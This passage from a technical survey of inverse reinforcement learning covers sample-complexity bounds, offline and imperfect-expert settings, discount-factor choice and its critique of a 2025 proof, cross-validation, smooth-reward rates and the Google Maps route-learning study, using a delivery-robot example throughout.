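The proof combines two kinds of hard problem. In one, every action leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except for one action that slightly favours the good state. The expert doesn't take this action, so a compatible reward has to make it less attractive, and the learner has to identify it. This is like finding one slightly biased coin among A fair ones. Since the final state earns or loses reward for up to H steps, a bias of about ε/H matters. Detecting such a bias takes on the order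 of (H²/ε²) log(1/δ) tosses per coin.

In the other kind of problem, the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of these states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, so identifying the right one takes a number of samples proportional to S. Repeating these problems in every state gives the factor S in front, and repeating them at every time step gives the extra H.

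The extra S inside the brackets comes from estimating the whole set. The 2021 bound grows only in proportion to S because it compares one chosen reward from each set. With a single reward, V is fixed, and the observer only has to estimate its average over the next states. Estimating all compatible rewards at once requires learning all of the next-state probabilities, because V can be whatever makes the effect of errors in them largest.

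The lower bound with unchanging dynamics is about 31,000 queries for the delivery floor with 16 squares, five actions, 20 time steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03. In the table, only one of these values changes at a time.

| Change | Minimum number of queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | 31,000 |
| Chance of failure 0.003 instead of 0.03 | 38,000 |
| 32 squares instead of 16 | 102,000 |
| 40 time steps instead of 20 | 124,000 |
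| Error of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 124,000 |

Metelli and colleagues also proved that sampling every state and action equally often achieves the same order, up to logarithmic factors. But the constants differ greatly, and their guarantee for the first row of the table requires more than 5 billion queries.

All of these figures count simulator queries, not human demonstrations. The main theorem assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so all 31,000 queries go towards learning the dynamics. An observer with an accurate map of a floor where every move succeeds already knows the dynamics and needs no queries.

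### Learning by exploration

Without a simulator, the learner has to begin each episode at the start and travel to the states it needs data on. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) developed AceIRL for this problem. Metelli and colleagues report that AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, again for one chosen reward from each set. The rewards it finds may lie outside any range fixed in advance.

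Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, object to how AceIRL's guarantee measures error. They constructed pairs of problems that are 0 apart by that measure, although the rewards compatible with each problem are 1 apart by the researchers' own measure. The researchers' measure uses the same V and A in both problems, computes the two resulting rewards, and compares how much reward a policy would collect under each.

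They also subtract a penalty from the estimated reward, and this penalty is larger for states and actions with less data. With high probability, the estimate then never exceeds the true reward. Without the penalty, a learner that plans with the estimate would go to a rarely seen square if its reward was overestimated by chance. With the penalty, a learner that plans perfectly loses at most ε, provided the estimate is accurate to within ε for the optimal policy.

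For a learner that explores and receives information about the expert's action at each step, on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² trips are enough, and on the order of H³SA × min(S, A)/ε² are necessary. Ignoring H and logarithms, the two bounds match when there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual, and they differ by a factor of 16/5 on the delivery floor. The upper bound holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With 20 time steps, 16 squares and five actions, this is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴, so the theorem applies only at extreme accuracy, far beyond any practical dataset.

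### Fixed datasets and coverage

Usually the observer can't explore and has only a fixed set of recordings. Zhao and colleagues use a number C to measure how well the recordings cover a policy. For each state, action and time step, they divide the probability that the policy goes there by the probability that a recording does. C is the sum of these ratios, divided by HS. If the policy visits the charging point on every trip but only one recording in a hundred does, the ratio is 100. If no recording goes there, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

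On the order of H⁴SC log N/ε² recordings are enough, where log N measures the variety of rewards under consideration and is at most of order S. If the recordings are the expert's own trips and the observer only wants the right totals for the expert's policy, the number falls to the order of H³S log N/ε², and each sample is one demonstration. With 20 time steps, 16 squares, 1,000 candidate choices of V and A, and a permitted error of 2 in the total, this second formula gives about 221,000 demonstrations, before constants and further logarithms.

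Most of these demonstrations are used to estimate the dynamics, which could be done with recordings of anyone. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, separate the two purposes by using one dataset of expert demonstrations and another recorded from a second policy, which takes the expert's actions at least some of the time and may also try others. They also require the expert's policy to be optimal only from its usual starting states, so it no longer matters what an agent would do in states the expert never reaches.

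Even unlimited recordings don't show what happens after moves that neither policy makes. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of rewards. One contains the rewards that are compatible under every possible outcome of those moves, and the other contains those that are compatible under at least one. The true set lies between them, and no amount of data from the same two policies can narrow the gap.

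Suppose the observer has no map, only recordings of the delivery robot driving straight to the customer. An unseen move might be a shortcut that takes the robot to the customer in one step, which would make the straight trip a mistake under the true reward, so even the true reward is missing from the guaranteed set. The set of possible rewards, meanwhile, includes a reward of 50 at the charging point, because perhaps no move leads there. Recordings of a robot wandering around the floor would show whether the shortcut exists and whether any move leads to the charging point, and they need no expert. Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for datasets that contain only the trips of an expert that never varies its actions.

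The expert demonstrations then have a smaller job. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given time step, the observer has to see each state that the expert visits only once. Suppose there are S such states, and each appears in a demonstration with probability at least p. The chance that n independent demonstrations all miss a particular state is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. By the union bound, the chance of missing any of them is at most S times as large, so with probability at least 1 − δ the observer sees them all after

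log(S/δ)/p demonstrations.

A 2025 method that computes the reward centroid, an average of compatible rewards, uses this count. With 100 states, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the count is about 760 demonstrations. Ten times as many states would raise it only to 990, but if the rarest state appeared in one demonstration in a thousand, it would be 7,600. After only 100 demonstrations, a state with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each one still has a 37 per cent chance of not having appeared.

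The number of expert demonstrations needed doesn't depend on ε. The accuracy of the estimated reward comes from the ordinary recordings, and the number of those needed grows as 1/ε². A small set of expert demonstrations can therefore complement a large set of ordinary recordings.

The table compares the upper bounds for a fixed chance of failure, leaving out constants and logarithms. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the ordinary recordings can contain, and q is the probability that the least likely of these combinations occurs in a recording.

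| Data | One sample | Sufficient number | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | One query | H³S²A/ε² | The reward in every state |
| Exploration with expert feedback | One trip by the learner | H⁴S²A/ε² | Totals for every policy |
| Expert demonstrations alone | One demonstration | H³S²/ε² | Totals for the expert's policy |
| Expert demonstrations and ordinary recordings | One trip | 1/p demonstrations and H³ZS/ε² + 1/q recordings | The guaranteed and possible sets of rewards |

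The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because they bound different errors. The third has the smallest bound in S and A partly because it requires so little of the estimate. An estimate can give accurate totals for the robot's straight trip and still be wrong about the charging point.

### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

Bounds that grow with the square of the number of states, S, are useless for camera images or robot arms, where S is enormous or infinite. Ordinary reinforcement learning often deals with this by assuming that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, so that the number of samples depends on d instead of S. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, even under this assumption, the number of expert samples needed to estimate the set of compatible rewards grows at least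 in proportion to S. This holds even if the observer can ask the expert about any state and the expert always gives the same answer for a given state.

The difficulty comes from the expert's policy, which can have a different action in every state even when the rewards and dynamics are simple. The expert's action in a single unobserved state can determine whether a reward is compatible with its behavior. If the observer knows the whole policy, on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states S.

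Lazzati and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no definition with a degree of compatibility. For a candidate reward, they subtract what the expert earns from the most that any policy could earn. The smaller this shortfall, the more compatible the reward. Min-max estimation minimises the same shortfall with an entropy bonus added. The table applies this measure of compatibility to the straight trip on the delivery floor.

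| Reward at the charging point | Best possible total | Expert's total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 7.65 | 7.29 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 10.94 | 7.29 | 3.65 |

The last two rewards are equally incompatible under the old definition, but 1.05 is nearly compatible under the new one, so a small sampling error can no longer make a perfect candidate look useless. The task becomes classification, in which the algorithm accepts a proposed reward if its estimated shortfall is below a threshold.

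The expert's total for one proposed reward is a single average, which the observer can estimate without learning the expert's action in every state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a trip of H steps earns between −H and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over

2H² log(2/δ)/ε² demonstrations

is within ε of the expert's expected total with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 steps, an error of 2 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this gives 738 demonstrations, whether the floor has sixteen squares or a million. Testing many rewards at once takes somewhat more, as in the older guarantees for matching the expert's performance.

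The best possible total depends on the dynamics, so the learner also has to explore. Lazzati and colleagues proposed CATY-IRL, an algorithm whose sample complexity doesn't depend on the number of states when the linear assumption holds. Without that assumption, exploration still takes on the order of (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) trips in the worst case, and CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithmic factors. The new definition therefore doesn't remove the dependence on S² for a small floor without useful features.

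A small shortfall doesn't show that a reward is correct or that it will transfer, because a reward of zero everywhere and r = 0.9 both have a shortfall of zero.

### What imperfect experts cost and what they add

All the set-based results above assume a perfect expert. If the delivery robot makes a detour, the true reward is no longer in the compatible set, and more recordings of the same detour only make the observer more certain of the wrong set. Lazzati and colleagues proved that if rewards are linear in a few features and no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives at any time step, only the zero reward is compatible. An expert who makes inconsistent mistakes can easily cause this.

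The 2025 paper *Reward Compatibility* uses the shortfall to extend the framework to experts who make mistakes. If the observer knows that the expert loses at most L, the true reward has a shortfall of at most L, so a threshold of L keeps it among the accepted candidates. This makes the reward more ambiguous. Suppose the robot drives straight to the customer, but the observer allows for a loss of 1.5. With the customer's reward fixed at 1, the upper limit on r rises from 1 to 1.21, and more demonstrations don't bring it back down. The scale has to be fixed somehow, because otherwise dividing any reward by a large enough number would bring its shortfall below the threshold.

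A second, less skilled demonstrator can also reduce ambiguity, if the observer knows roughly how unskilled they are. The perfect robot never goes near the charging point, so its trips put no lower limit on r. Suppose a novice drives to the charging point, passes through it, and reaches the customer after nine moves. Under the true reward, the novice earns

0.9⁹ × 10 + 0.9³ × r = 3.87 + 0.729r.

If the observer knows that the novice's total is within 4 of the best total of 7.29, r must be at least −0.80. If it is within 3.5, r must be at least −0.12. The novice's mistake gives a lower bound on r that no number of perfect trips on the same floor could, because someone who strongly disliked the charging point would have lost more by passing through it.

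This works only if the assumed limit on the loss is right. If r were really −1, the novice would lose 4.14, and an observer who assumed a loss of at most 4 would exclude the true reward. The observer can't work out this limit from the recordings alone, because the loss depends on the unknown reward, so they need other evidence of the novice's skill, such as how much the novice earned on earlier deliveries with a known reward.

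## Matching the complexity of the reward model to the size of the dataset (2022 to 2026)

An observer has to decide how complex a reward to fit to the available recordings. A reward class that is too simple leaves an approximation error, while one that is too rich can overfit to accidents of the sample. The discount factor may matter in a similar way, because a low one makes the learner look only a few steps ahead. Several studies since 2022 have tried to work out how these choices should depend on the amount of data.

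### A reward that is quick to learn from

A robot with an inferred reward usually still has to learn a policy from it by trial and error, and it may get few trials. Damiani, Manganini and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Sample Efficiency and Suboptimality in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the reward r and the discount factor g together, for a learner who will later have M samples. They look for the pair that minimises

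the largest loss of any policy that the learner might end up with.

The loss is relative to the expert, under the expert's true reward and discount factor. The learner might end up with any policy that looks best under some estimate of the action values within ε(M, g) of the correct ones for r and g. Damiani and colleagues take this error to be

ε(M, g) = gc/((1 − g)√M),

where c is a constant. With g = 0.99 the learner needs 9,801 times as many samples as with g = 0.5 for the same accuracy. With g = 0 the error disappears, because the learner only has to compare immediate rewards.

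A discount factor of zero works only if the expert's action earns the highest immediate reward in every state. On the delivery floor, the observer could use the true action values as the reward. At the starting square, the robot would receive 7.29 for driving right, 6.56 for staying put and 5.90 for moving up, so it would drive right without any planning. But these values depend on the layout of the floor, so if a wall blocked the corridor, the robot would keep driving into it and never reach the customer.

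The observer can't solve the problem in its original form, because it contains the expert's true reward and discount factor. Damiani and colleagues make four replacements:

1. They measure how far the learner's actions are from the expert's, instead of the loss. An earlier theorem limits the loss in terms of this distance if small changes in states and actions have small enough effects.
2. They use the expert's action values under r and g in place of the best possible ones. The two are equal if the expert is optimal for r, and the observer can estimate the expert's values without solving for a new policy.
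3. They consider every policy that seems at least as good as the expert's on average over the recorded states, and not only the best one.
4. They estimate the expert's values from the N samples available now, and add an allowance of 2ε(M, g) + 2ε(N, g) for the errors in both datasets.

The algorithm then alternates between finding the permitted policy that is furthest from the expert's and adjusting r and g to bring it closer. Considering more policies and adding an allowance make the result more cautious, but using the expert's values does not, because they can be far below the best possible values when the expert isn't optimal for r. The final problem therefore no longer guarantees a small loss for every reward it considers.

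The main experiment used a control problem whose state was a single number. The true reward penalised the squares of the state and the action, so the expert, whose discount factor was 0.9, steered towards zero. The method could mix this reward with the action values of a second expert with its own target. When that target was also zero, the method selected the action values and a discount factor of zero. When the target was 0.4, the action values would have misled the learner, and the method selected the true reward and a discount factor of 0.9. The observer had 200 samples and the later learner had an unlimited number, so this test didn't vary M.

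Damiani and colleagues then trained policies on both rewards. In the original system, both led to the right policy, but the action values needed fewer samples. After the dynamics changed, the action values still gave better results with few samples, but only the true reward eventually led to the right policy. In the mountain-car problem, a reward for copying a slightly wrong policy was also faster to learn from than the true reward but led to a worse final policy. They had built the copying reward by hand from a disturbed optimal policy, so the comparison shows why such a reward can be worth choosing but doesn't test whether an observer could infer one.

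### The case for a shorter horizon

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a shortage of expert data. Let γ be the expert's discount factor and g the lower one that the observer uses, both to infer the reward and to compute a policy from it. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N recorded state-action pairs, their theorem states that the policy's loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

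2/(1 − g)² × √(L/(2N)) + (γ − g)/((1 − γ)(1 − g)).

L is the logarithm of SP/δ, where S is the number of states and P is the number of policies that are optimal for some reward in the class at discount factor g. (The theorem itself has 2δ in place of δ, but the proof gives δ.)

The first term is the estimation error, which grows with g through 1/(1 − g)² and, according to Xu and colleagues, through the number of policies. They argue that a short-sighted agent has few possible policies, so a small dataset is less likely to lead to a wrong one. The second term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which falls to zero as g approaches γ. The sum should be smallest at some g between 0 and γ.

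Intuitively, a lower discount factor makes errors in the estimated rewards of distant squares matter less relative to the rewards of neighbouring squares. For example, if the observer overestimates the reward at a square three moves away by 0.1, the value of going there and staying rises by 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.9, but by only 0.025 at 0.5.

The proof uses the formula for compatible rewards in terms of V and A to bound the reward error by the error in the estimated policy. It then bounds the policy error with a concentration inequality, and multiplies the reward error by 2/(1 − g) to convert it into a loss.

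### Problems in the proof

The concentration step uses McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose a quantity depends on N independent samples, and changing one sample can change it by at most c. The chance that it exceeds its average by t or more is then at most

exp(−2t²/(Nc²)).

Here c is 1/(1 − g), because one observation can determine the estimated action in a whole state. The appendix uses this formula correctly, but the main text has exp(−2Nt²/c²), with N in the numerator. That version would be right for an average of N numbers, where one sample changes the result by only c/N, but the estimated policy is not an average. With the correct formula, the error bound is c√(NL/2), which grows with N and, from the first sample onwards, is larger than c, the maximum possible error. Xu and colleagues argue in the appendix that large errors still become less likely as N grows. At a fixed confidence level,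 though, their formula gives a weaker guarantee with more data, so the factor 1/√N in the theorem doesn't follow.

The error term also does not measure the effect of missing data. It is positive only where the estimated policy takes an action that the expert never takes. In this proof, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the observer leaves the action blank in states without recordings. The estimated policy therefore never contains a wrong action, and the error term is zero even after only one observation.

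A zero here means only that the estimated set of compatible rewards contains the true one. With a single observation, this is unsurprising because the set is so large. The set also contains many wrong rewards, and the loss depends on which of them the method picks. The Hausdorff distance that Metelli and colleagues used accounts for these wrong rewards.

The third problem is the number of policies. Xu and colleagues require every reward in the class to have exactly one best immediate action in each state, and conclude that only one policy is possible at a discount factor of zero. This is true only if all the rewards share the same best immediate action in each state. If that action can differ between rewards, every policy is possible. The delivery floor, with five actions available in each of sixteen squares, has about 153 billion policies.

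Even if the best immediate actions are fixed, the number of policies doesn't rise gradually with the discount factor. Xu and colleagues prove that a policy that is possible at a low discount factor is also possible at a higher one, but the same argument works in reverse. Take a policy that is optimal at 0.9, with state values V. For any lower discount factor g above zero, add

(0.9/g − 1) × V(s)

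to the reward of every action in state s. At discount factor g, the state values are then (0.9/g) × V, and each state has the same best action as before. Every action in a state receives the same addition, so the best immediate action also stays the same and the new reward belongs to the class.

For g = 0.5 on the delivery floor, this adds 5.83 at the start, 6.48 and 7.20 along the corridor, and 8 at the customer's square. A short-sighted robot takes the same route because the reward now rises at every step. P is therefore the same for all discount factors above zero. A lower discount factor can simplify the set of policies only if something else, such as a small number of features, limits how the reward varies between states.

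A smaller mistake affects the first term. An earlier theorem in the same proof bounds A by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the expert's discount factor, but the concentration step uses 1/(1 − g). Correcting this would make the first term larger and less sensitive to g.

### How much data the bound would need

Even if the theorem held as stated, it would say little about small datasets. With rewards between 0 and 1, no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the loss can't either. The second term of the bound equals

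1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − g).

The bound therefore improves on this trivial limit only if the first term is smaller than 1/(1 − g). Solving for N gives

N > 2L/(1 − g)².

The smallest grid in the experiments had 100 squares and nine actions. The table gives the required number of state-action pairs for this grid with δ = 0.05, for the smallest and largest possible P.

| Discount factor used in learning | Pairs needed if P = 1 | Pairs needed if every policy is possible |
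|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 455 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,819 |
| 0.9 | 1,520 | 45,500 |
| 0.99 | 152,000 | 4,550,000 |

The experiments measured the amount of data relative to the number of squares. At one pair per square, there are 100 pairs, and the bound would be informative only for discount factors below about 0.61, even if only one policy were possible. If every policy is possible, 100 pairs are too few for an informative bound at any discount factor. The bound is still weak just beyond these thresholds. When γ = 0.99 and g = 0.9, its second term alone is 90, while the trivial limit is 100.

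The bound does make a prediction about how the best discount factor changes with the amount of data. If L stays fixed, the sum of the two terms is smallest at

g = 1 − √(8L/N),

as long as this lies between 0 and γ. With L = 7.6, the best discount factor is 0.22 for 100 pairs, 0.75 for 1,000 and 0.92 for 10,000. If L grows with g the numbers change, but the direction doesn't. More data shrink only the first term, which favours low discount factors, so the best value can never fall as the dataset grows.

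### Experiments with a true discount factor of 0.99

Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of grid, with ten random grids of each kind. One kind was 10-by-10 with four rewarded goal squares, and another was 15-by-15 with six. The other two were 10-by-10 with rewards that depended on coloured objects. Each action had a 10 per cent chance of producing a random move. The researchers inferred rewards with a modified version of Ng and Russell's linear program, then counted the squares where the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert's. This count is only a rough substitute for the loss, since some wrong actions add much more to the loss than others.

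With limited data, raising the discount factor from zero usually reduced the number of errors to a minimum, then increased it sharply. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data. It was high with very little data, dropped sharply with somewhat more, and then gradually rose again as data accumulated.

The drop contradicts the bound's prediction. Xu and colleagues explain that a high discount factor helps when data is very scarce because it lets the method generalize to nearby unseen squares. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't account for this benefit, because its estimation term grows with the discount factor for any amount of data. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a lower discount factor is useful than that the proposed reason is correct.

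When data were plentiful, the linear program made few errors, even at low discount factors. The bound doesn't predict this either, because its second term is large when the discount factor is low. The errors were few because the reward is ambiguous. An observer who knows the expert's whole policy can find a reward that explains it at almost any discount factor, for example one that rises along the expert's route.

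Some of the advantage of a shorter horizon may come from the test setup. The linear program evaluated the expert's behaviour as if every trip ended at the first square without a recording. Cutting trips short matters more to a learner that looks far ahead, so it could account for part of the increase in errors at high discount factors.

The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues produced similar patterns in tests with planning horizons of up to 20 steps. In these tests, the recordings were shortened to match the horizon, while the total number of recorded steps stayed the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gave five trips, while a horizon of five gave twenty trips from random starting squares. The shorter horizon therefore came with more varied data, which an observer with a fixed set of recordings wouldn't have.

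### Cross-validation

An observer doesn't need a correct bound to choose a discount factor. Xu and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data that the method hasn't seen:

1. Set aside 20 per cent of the state-action pairs.
2. Draw 20 discount factors at random between 0 and 0.99.
3. For each one, infer a reward from the remaining 80 per cent and compute its best policy.
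4. Choose the discount factor whose policy makes the fewest errors on the pairs set aside.

The chosen policies made fewer errors than those learned with the true discount factor. They were almost as good as the best policies found by using all the data for training and checking every square against the expert.

The same procedure can choose the number of features, the strength of a penalty or the size of a neural network, but the test is imprecise when the dataset is small. If a policy is wrong 30 per cent of the time, its measured error rate on 20 independent pairs is typically off by 10 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that 1,337 validation pairs are enough to measure the error rates of 20 candidates to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Testing 200 candidates would raise this only to 1,798.

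The validation pairs also should not duplicate the training pairs. If the delivery robot waits at the customer's square for seven steps and some of those steps end up in each set, the validation partly tests whether the method has memorized that square. Setting aside whole trips, or all the recordings from certain squares, gives a more reliable test.

Cross-validation measures only how well a reward predicts the expert's behaviour in the same environment, so it can't distinguish between the charging-point rewards with r below 1, even with more straight trips. An observer who needs a reward that works on other floors could set aside all the recordings from one floor and test on those.

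### The best number of parameters for a smooth reward

When the reward varies smoothly over a continuous space, we can estimate how model size should grow with the data. Suppose d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each state, and the reward has b bounded derivatives. If we divide the space into cells with sides of length h, a simple polynomial in each cell can approximate the reward to within about hᵇ. There are about h⁻ᵈ cells and roughly as many parameters p, so the squared approximation error is about p^(−2b/d).

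Estimating p parameters from N observations adds a squared estimation error of about p/N. Leaving out constants,

squared error ≈ p^(−2b/d) + p/N.

The table gives the total for d = 2 and b = 2, where the first term is 1/p².

| Parameters | Squared error, 1,000 observations | Squared error, 1 million observations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| 13 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 126 | 0.126 | 0.0002 |

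The model with 126 parameters does worse than the one with four when there are only 1,000 observations. But it is by far the best of the three models with a million observations, while the four-parameter model has hardly improved.

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero shows that the best p grows as N^(d/(2b + d)). Substituting this into the sum gives a squared error of order

N^(−2b/(2b + d)).

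The rate is slower than the 1/n rate for linear rewards with a fixed number of features, because here the number of parameters has to grow with n. The next table shows what is needed to cut the squared error to a tenth when b = 2.

| Numbers describing the state (d) | Increase in data | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 178 times | 18 times |
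| 10 | 3,200 times | 316 times |

Smoothness offsets some of the cost. With b = 4, ten dimensions require only 178 times as much data.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) proved this rate for inverse reinforcement learning, up to logarithmic factors, in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their expert is entropy-regularised, and the smoothness assumption applies to the expert's action values Q rather than to the reward itself. The observer has one long recording of N state-action pairs.

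The method first fits a policy by maximum likelihood, using a neural network to represent the action values. It then multiplies the logarithm of this policy by the temperature and uses potential shaping to turn the result into the compatible reward with the smallest mean square. The mean is taken over the states and actions in the expert's long-run behaviour, so errors in states the expert rarely visits get little weight.

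Selecting a reward in this way is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular onto a plane, and a projection never moves two points further apart. The error in the selected reward is therefore no larger than the temperature times the error in the logarithm of the policy. Belomestny and colleagues show that the policy error has the same two parts as in the simple calculation, an approximation error and an estimation error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network needs about ε^(−d/b) parameters to approximate the action values to within ε, which matches an approximation error of p^(−b/d). The estimation error is of order p/N, multiplied by the number of actions and the mixing time. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps before the expert's state barely depends on where it started. If it is 10 steps, 1,000 consecutive observations are worth about 100 independent ones.

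They also proved a lower bound with the same dependence on N. The proof starts with a flat set of action values and adds many small bumps, each of which may be present or absent:

1. A bump of width h can have a height of about hᵇ without breaking the smoothness assumption.
2. The expert is near any given bump in a fraction of about hᵈ of the observations, and each of those carries information proportional to the squared height. The total information about one bump is therefore of order N × h^(2b + d).
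3. If h is about N^(−1/(2b + d)), this total stays below a small constant, so no method can reliably tell whether the bump is there.
4. Wrong guesses about many bumps add up to a squared error of order h^(2b), which is N^(−2b/(2b + d)).

Belomestny and colleagues fix the potential shaping in advance for the lower bound. The upper bound is for the reward with the smallest average square, whose shaping depends on the expert's policy. The two bounds have the same rate but apply to slightly different targets.

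The upper bound also assumes that the observer can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown, the paper's algorithm uses a second recording of the same length. Its error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at a discount factor γ of 0.9, and other constants that can grow with the number of functions used to approximate the dynamics. The fast rate therefore doesn't automatically carry over to an observer who doesn't know the dynamics.

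### 360 million parameters in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) used far more data than any of the other studies. It inferred route preferences from 110 million training routes and kept 10 million for validation. The road network had 200 million states, each representing a road segment. Because of the computation required, the study first compared reward models in nine metropolitan areas. The table shows how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the route a person took. All the inferred rewards in it come from the same algorithm.

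| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | not given | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in the road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One number per connection between road segments | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one number per connection | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

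Replacing the linear reward with the largest one raised the share of routes matched by 4.8 percentage points for cars and 6.2 for two-wheelers. The choice of algorithm mattered less, at least among methods that model people's choices as partly random. With the largest reward, three such methods matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of car routes.

Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports relative gains in match rate of 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers over the hand-tuned penalties. The worldwide match rate for cars rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, and the two-wheeler rates in the table give a gain of 24.3 per cent. The reported gains match these rates to within about 0.2 percentage points. The paper describes the 16 to 24 per cent as an improvement in the global match rate, but the two-wheeler result comes only from the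 nine metropolitan areas.

A model with 360 million parameters and 110 million routes has more than three parameters per route, too many by the simple p/N calculation. It is feasible partly because each route crosses many connections, so one trip provides information about many parameters. The model also starts from the hand-tuned penalties, and an L1 penalty on the size of each connection's parameter discourages changes that the data don't support. The data therefore probably have to determine far fewer than 360 million parameters.

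The additional parameters can also capture details that the road features miss. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned penalties sent drivers on a long detour. The largest model learned a correction for that one stretch of road. A linear reward would treat all roads with the same features alike, however many trips it learned from.

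The richer models weren't better by every measure. A reward with one number per connection and no neural network matched more car routes than the linear reward, but its average negative log-likelihood was worse, at 26.7 compared with 3.9, because it gave some of the routes that people took a very low probability. Adding the neural network brought the figure down to 2.9. A navigation service mainly needs the best route, but someone predicting the full range of behaviour would have rejected the model without the network.

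Barnes and colleagues also varied a planning horizon and got the best accuracy at 10 steps. This doesn't support the argument for a lower discount factor, because their planner still counts all the rewards up to the destination. The horizon only sets how many steps the model treats as partly random before it assumes that the driver follows the best route. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, by weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

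The study used a dataset of fixed size, so it doesn't show how many routes the largest model needs to overtake the linear one. The two-wheeler dataset was significantly smaller than the one for cars, yet the largest model gained more there, perhaps because the regions and vehicles differ. The recordings came from people using the app's navigation, and some of them may have followed its suggestions. Matching the routes of those people is weaker evidence about their preferences than matching routes they chose themselves.

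So many people contributed that all these routes came from only two weeks. A dataset this large can therefore be recent, but the reward it supports describes drivers in general. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate reward for each region, and accuracy fell when they used one region's reward in another. They suggest personalised rewards as a next step, but a single driver makes only a few dozen trips in two weeks, so a personalised model would again have to learn from a small dataset.
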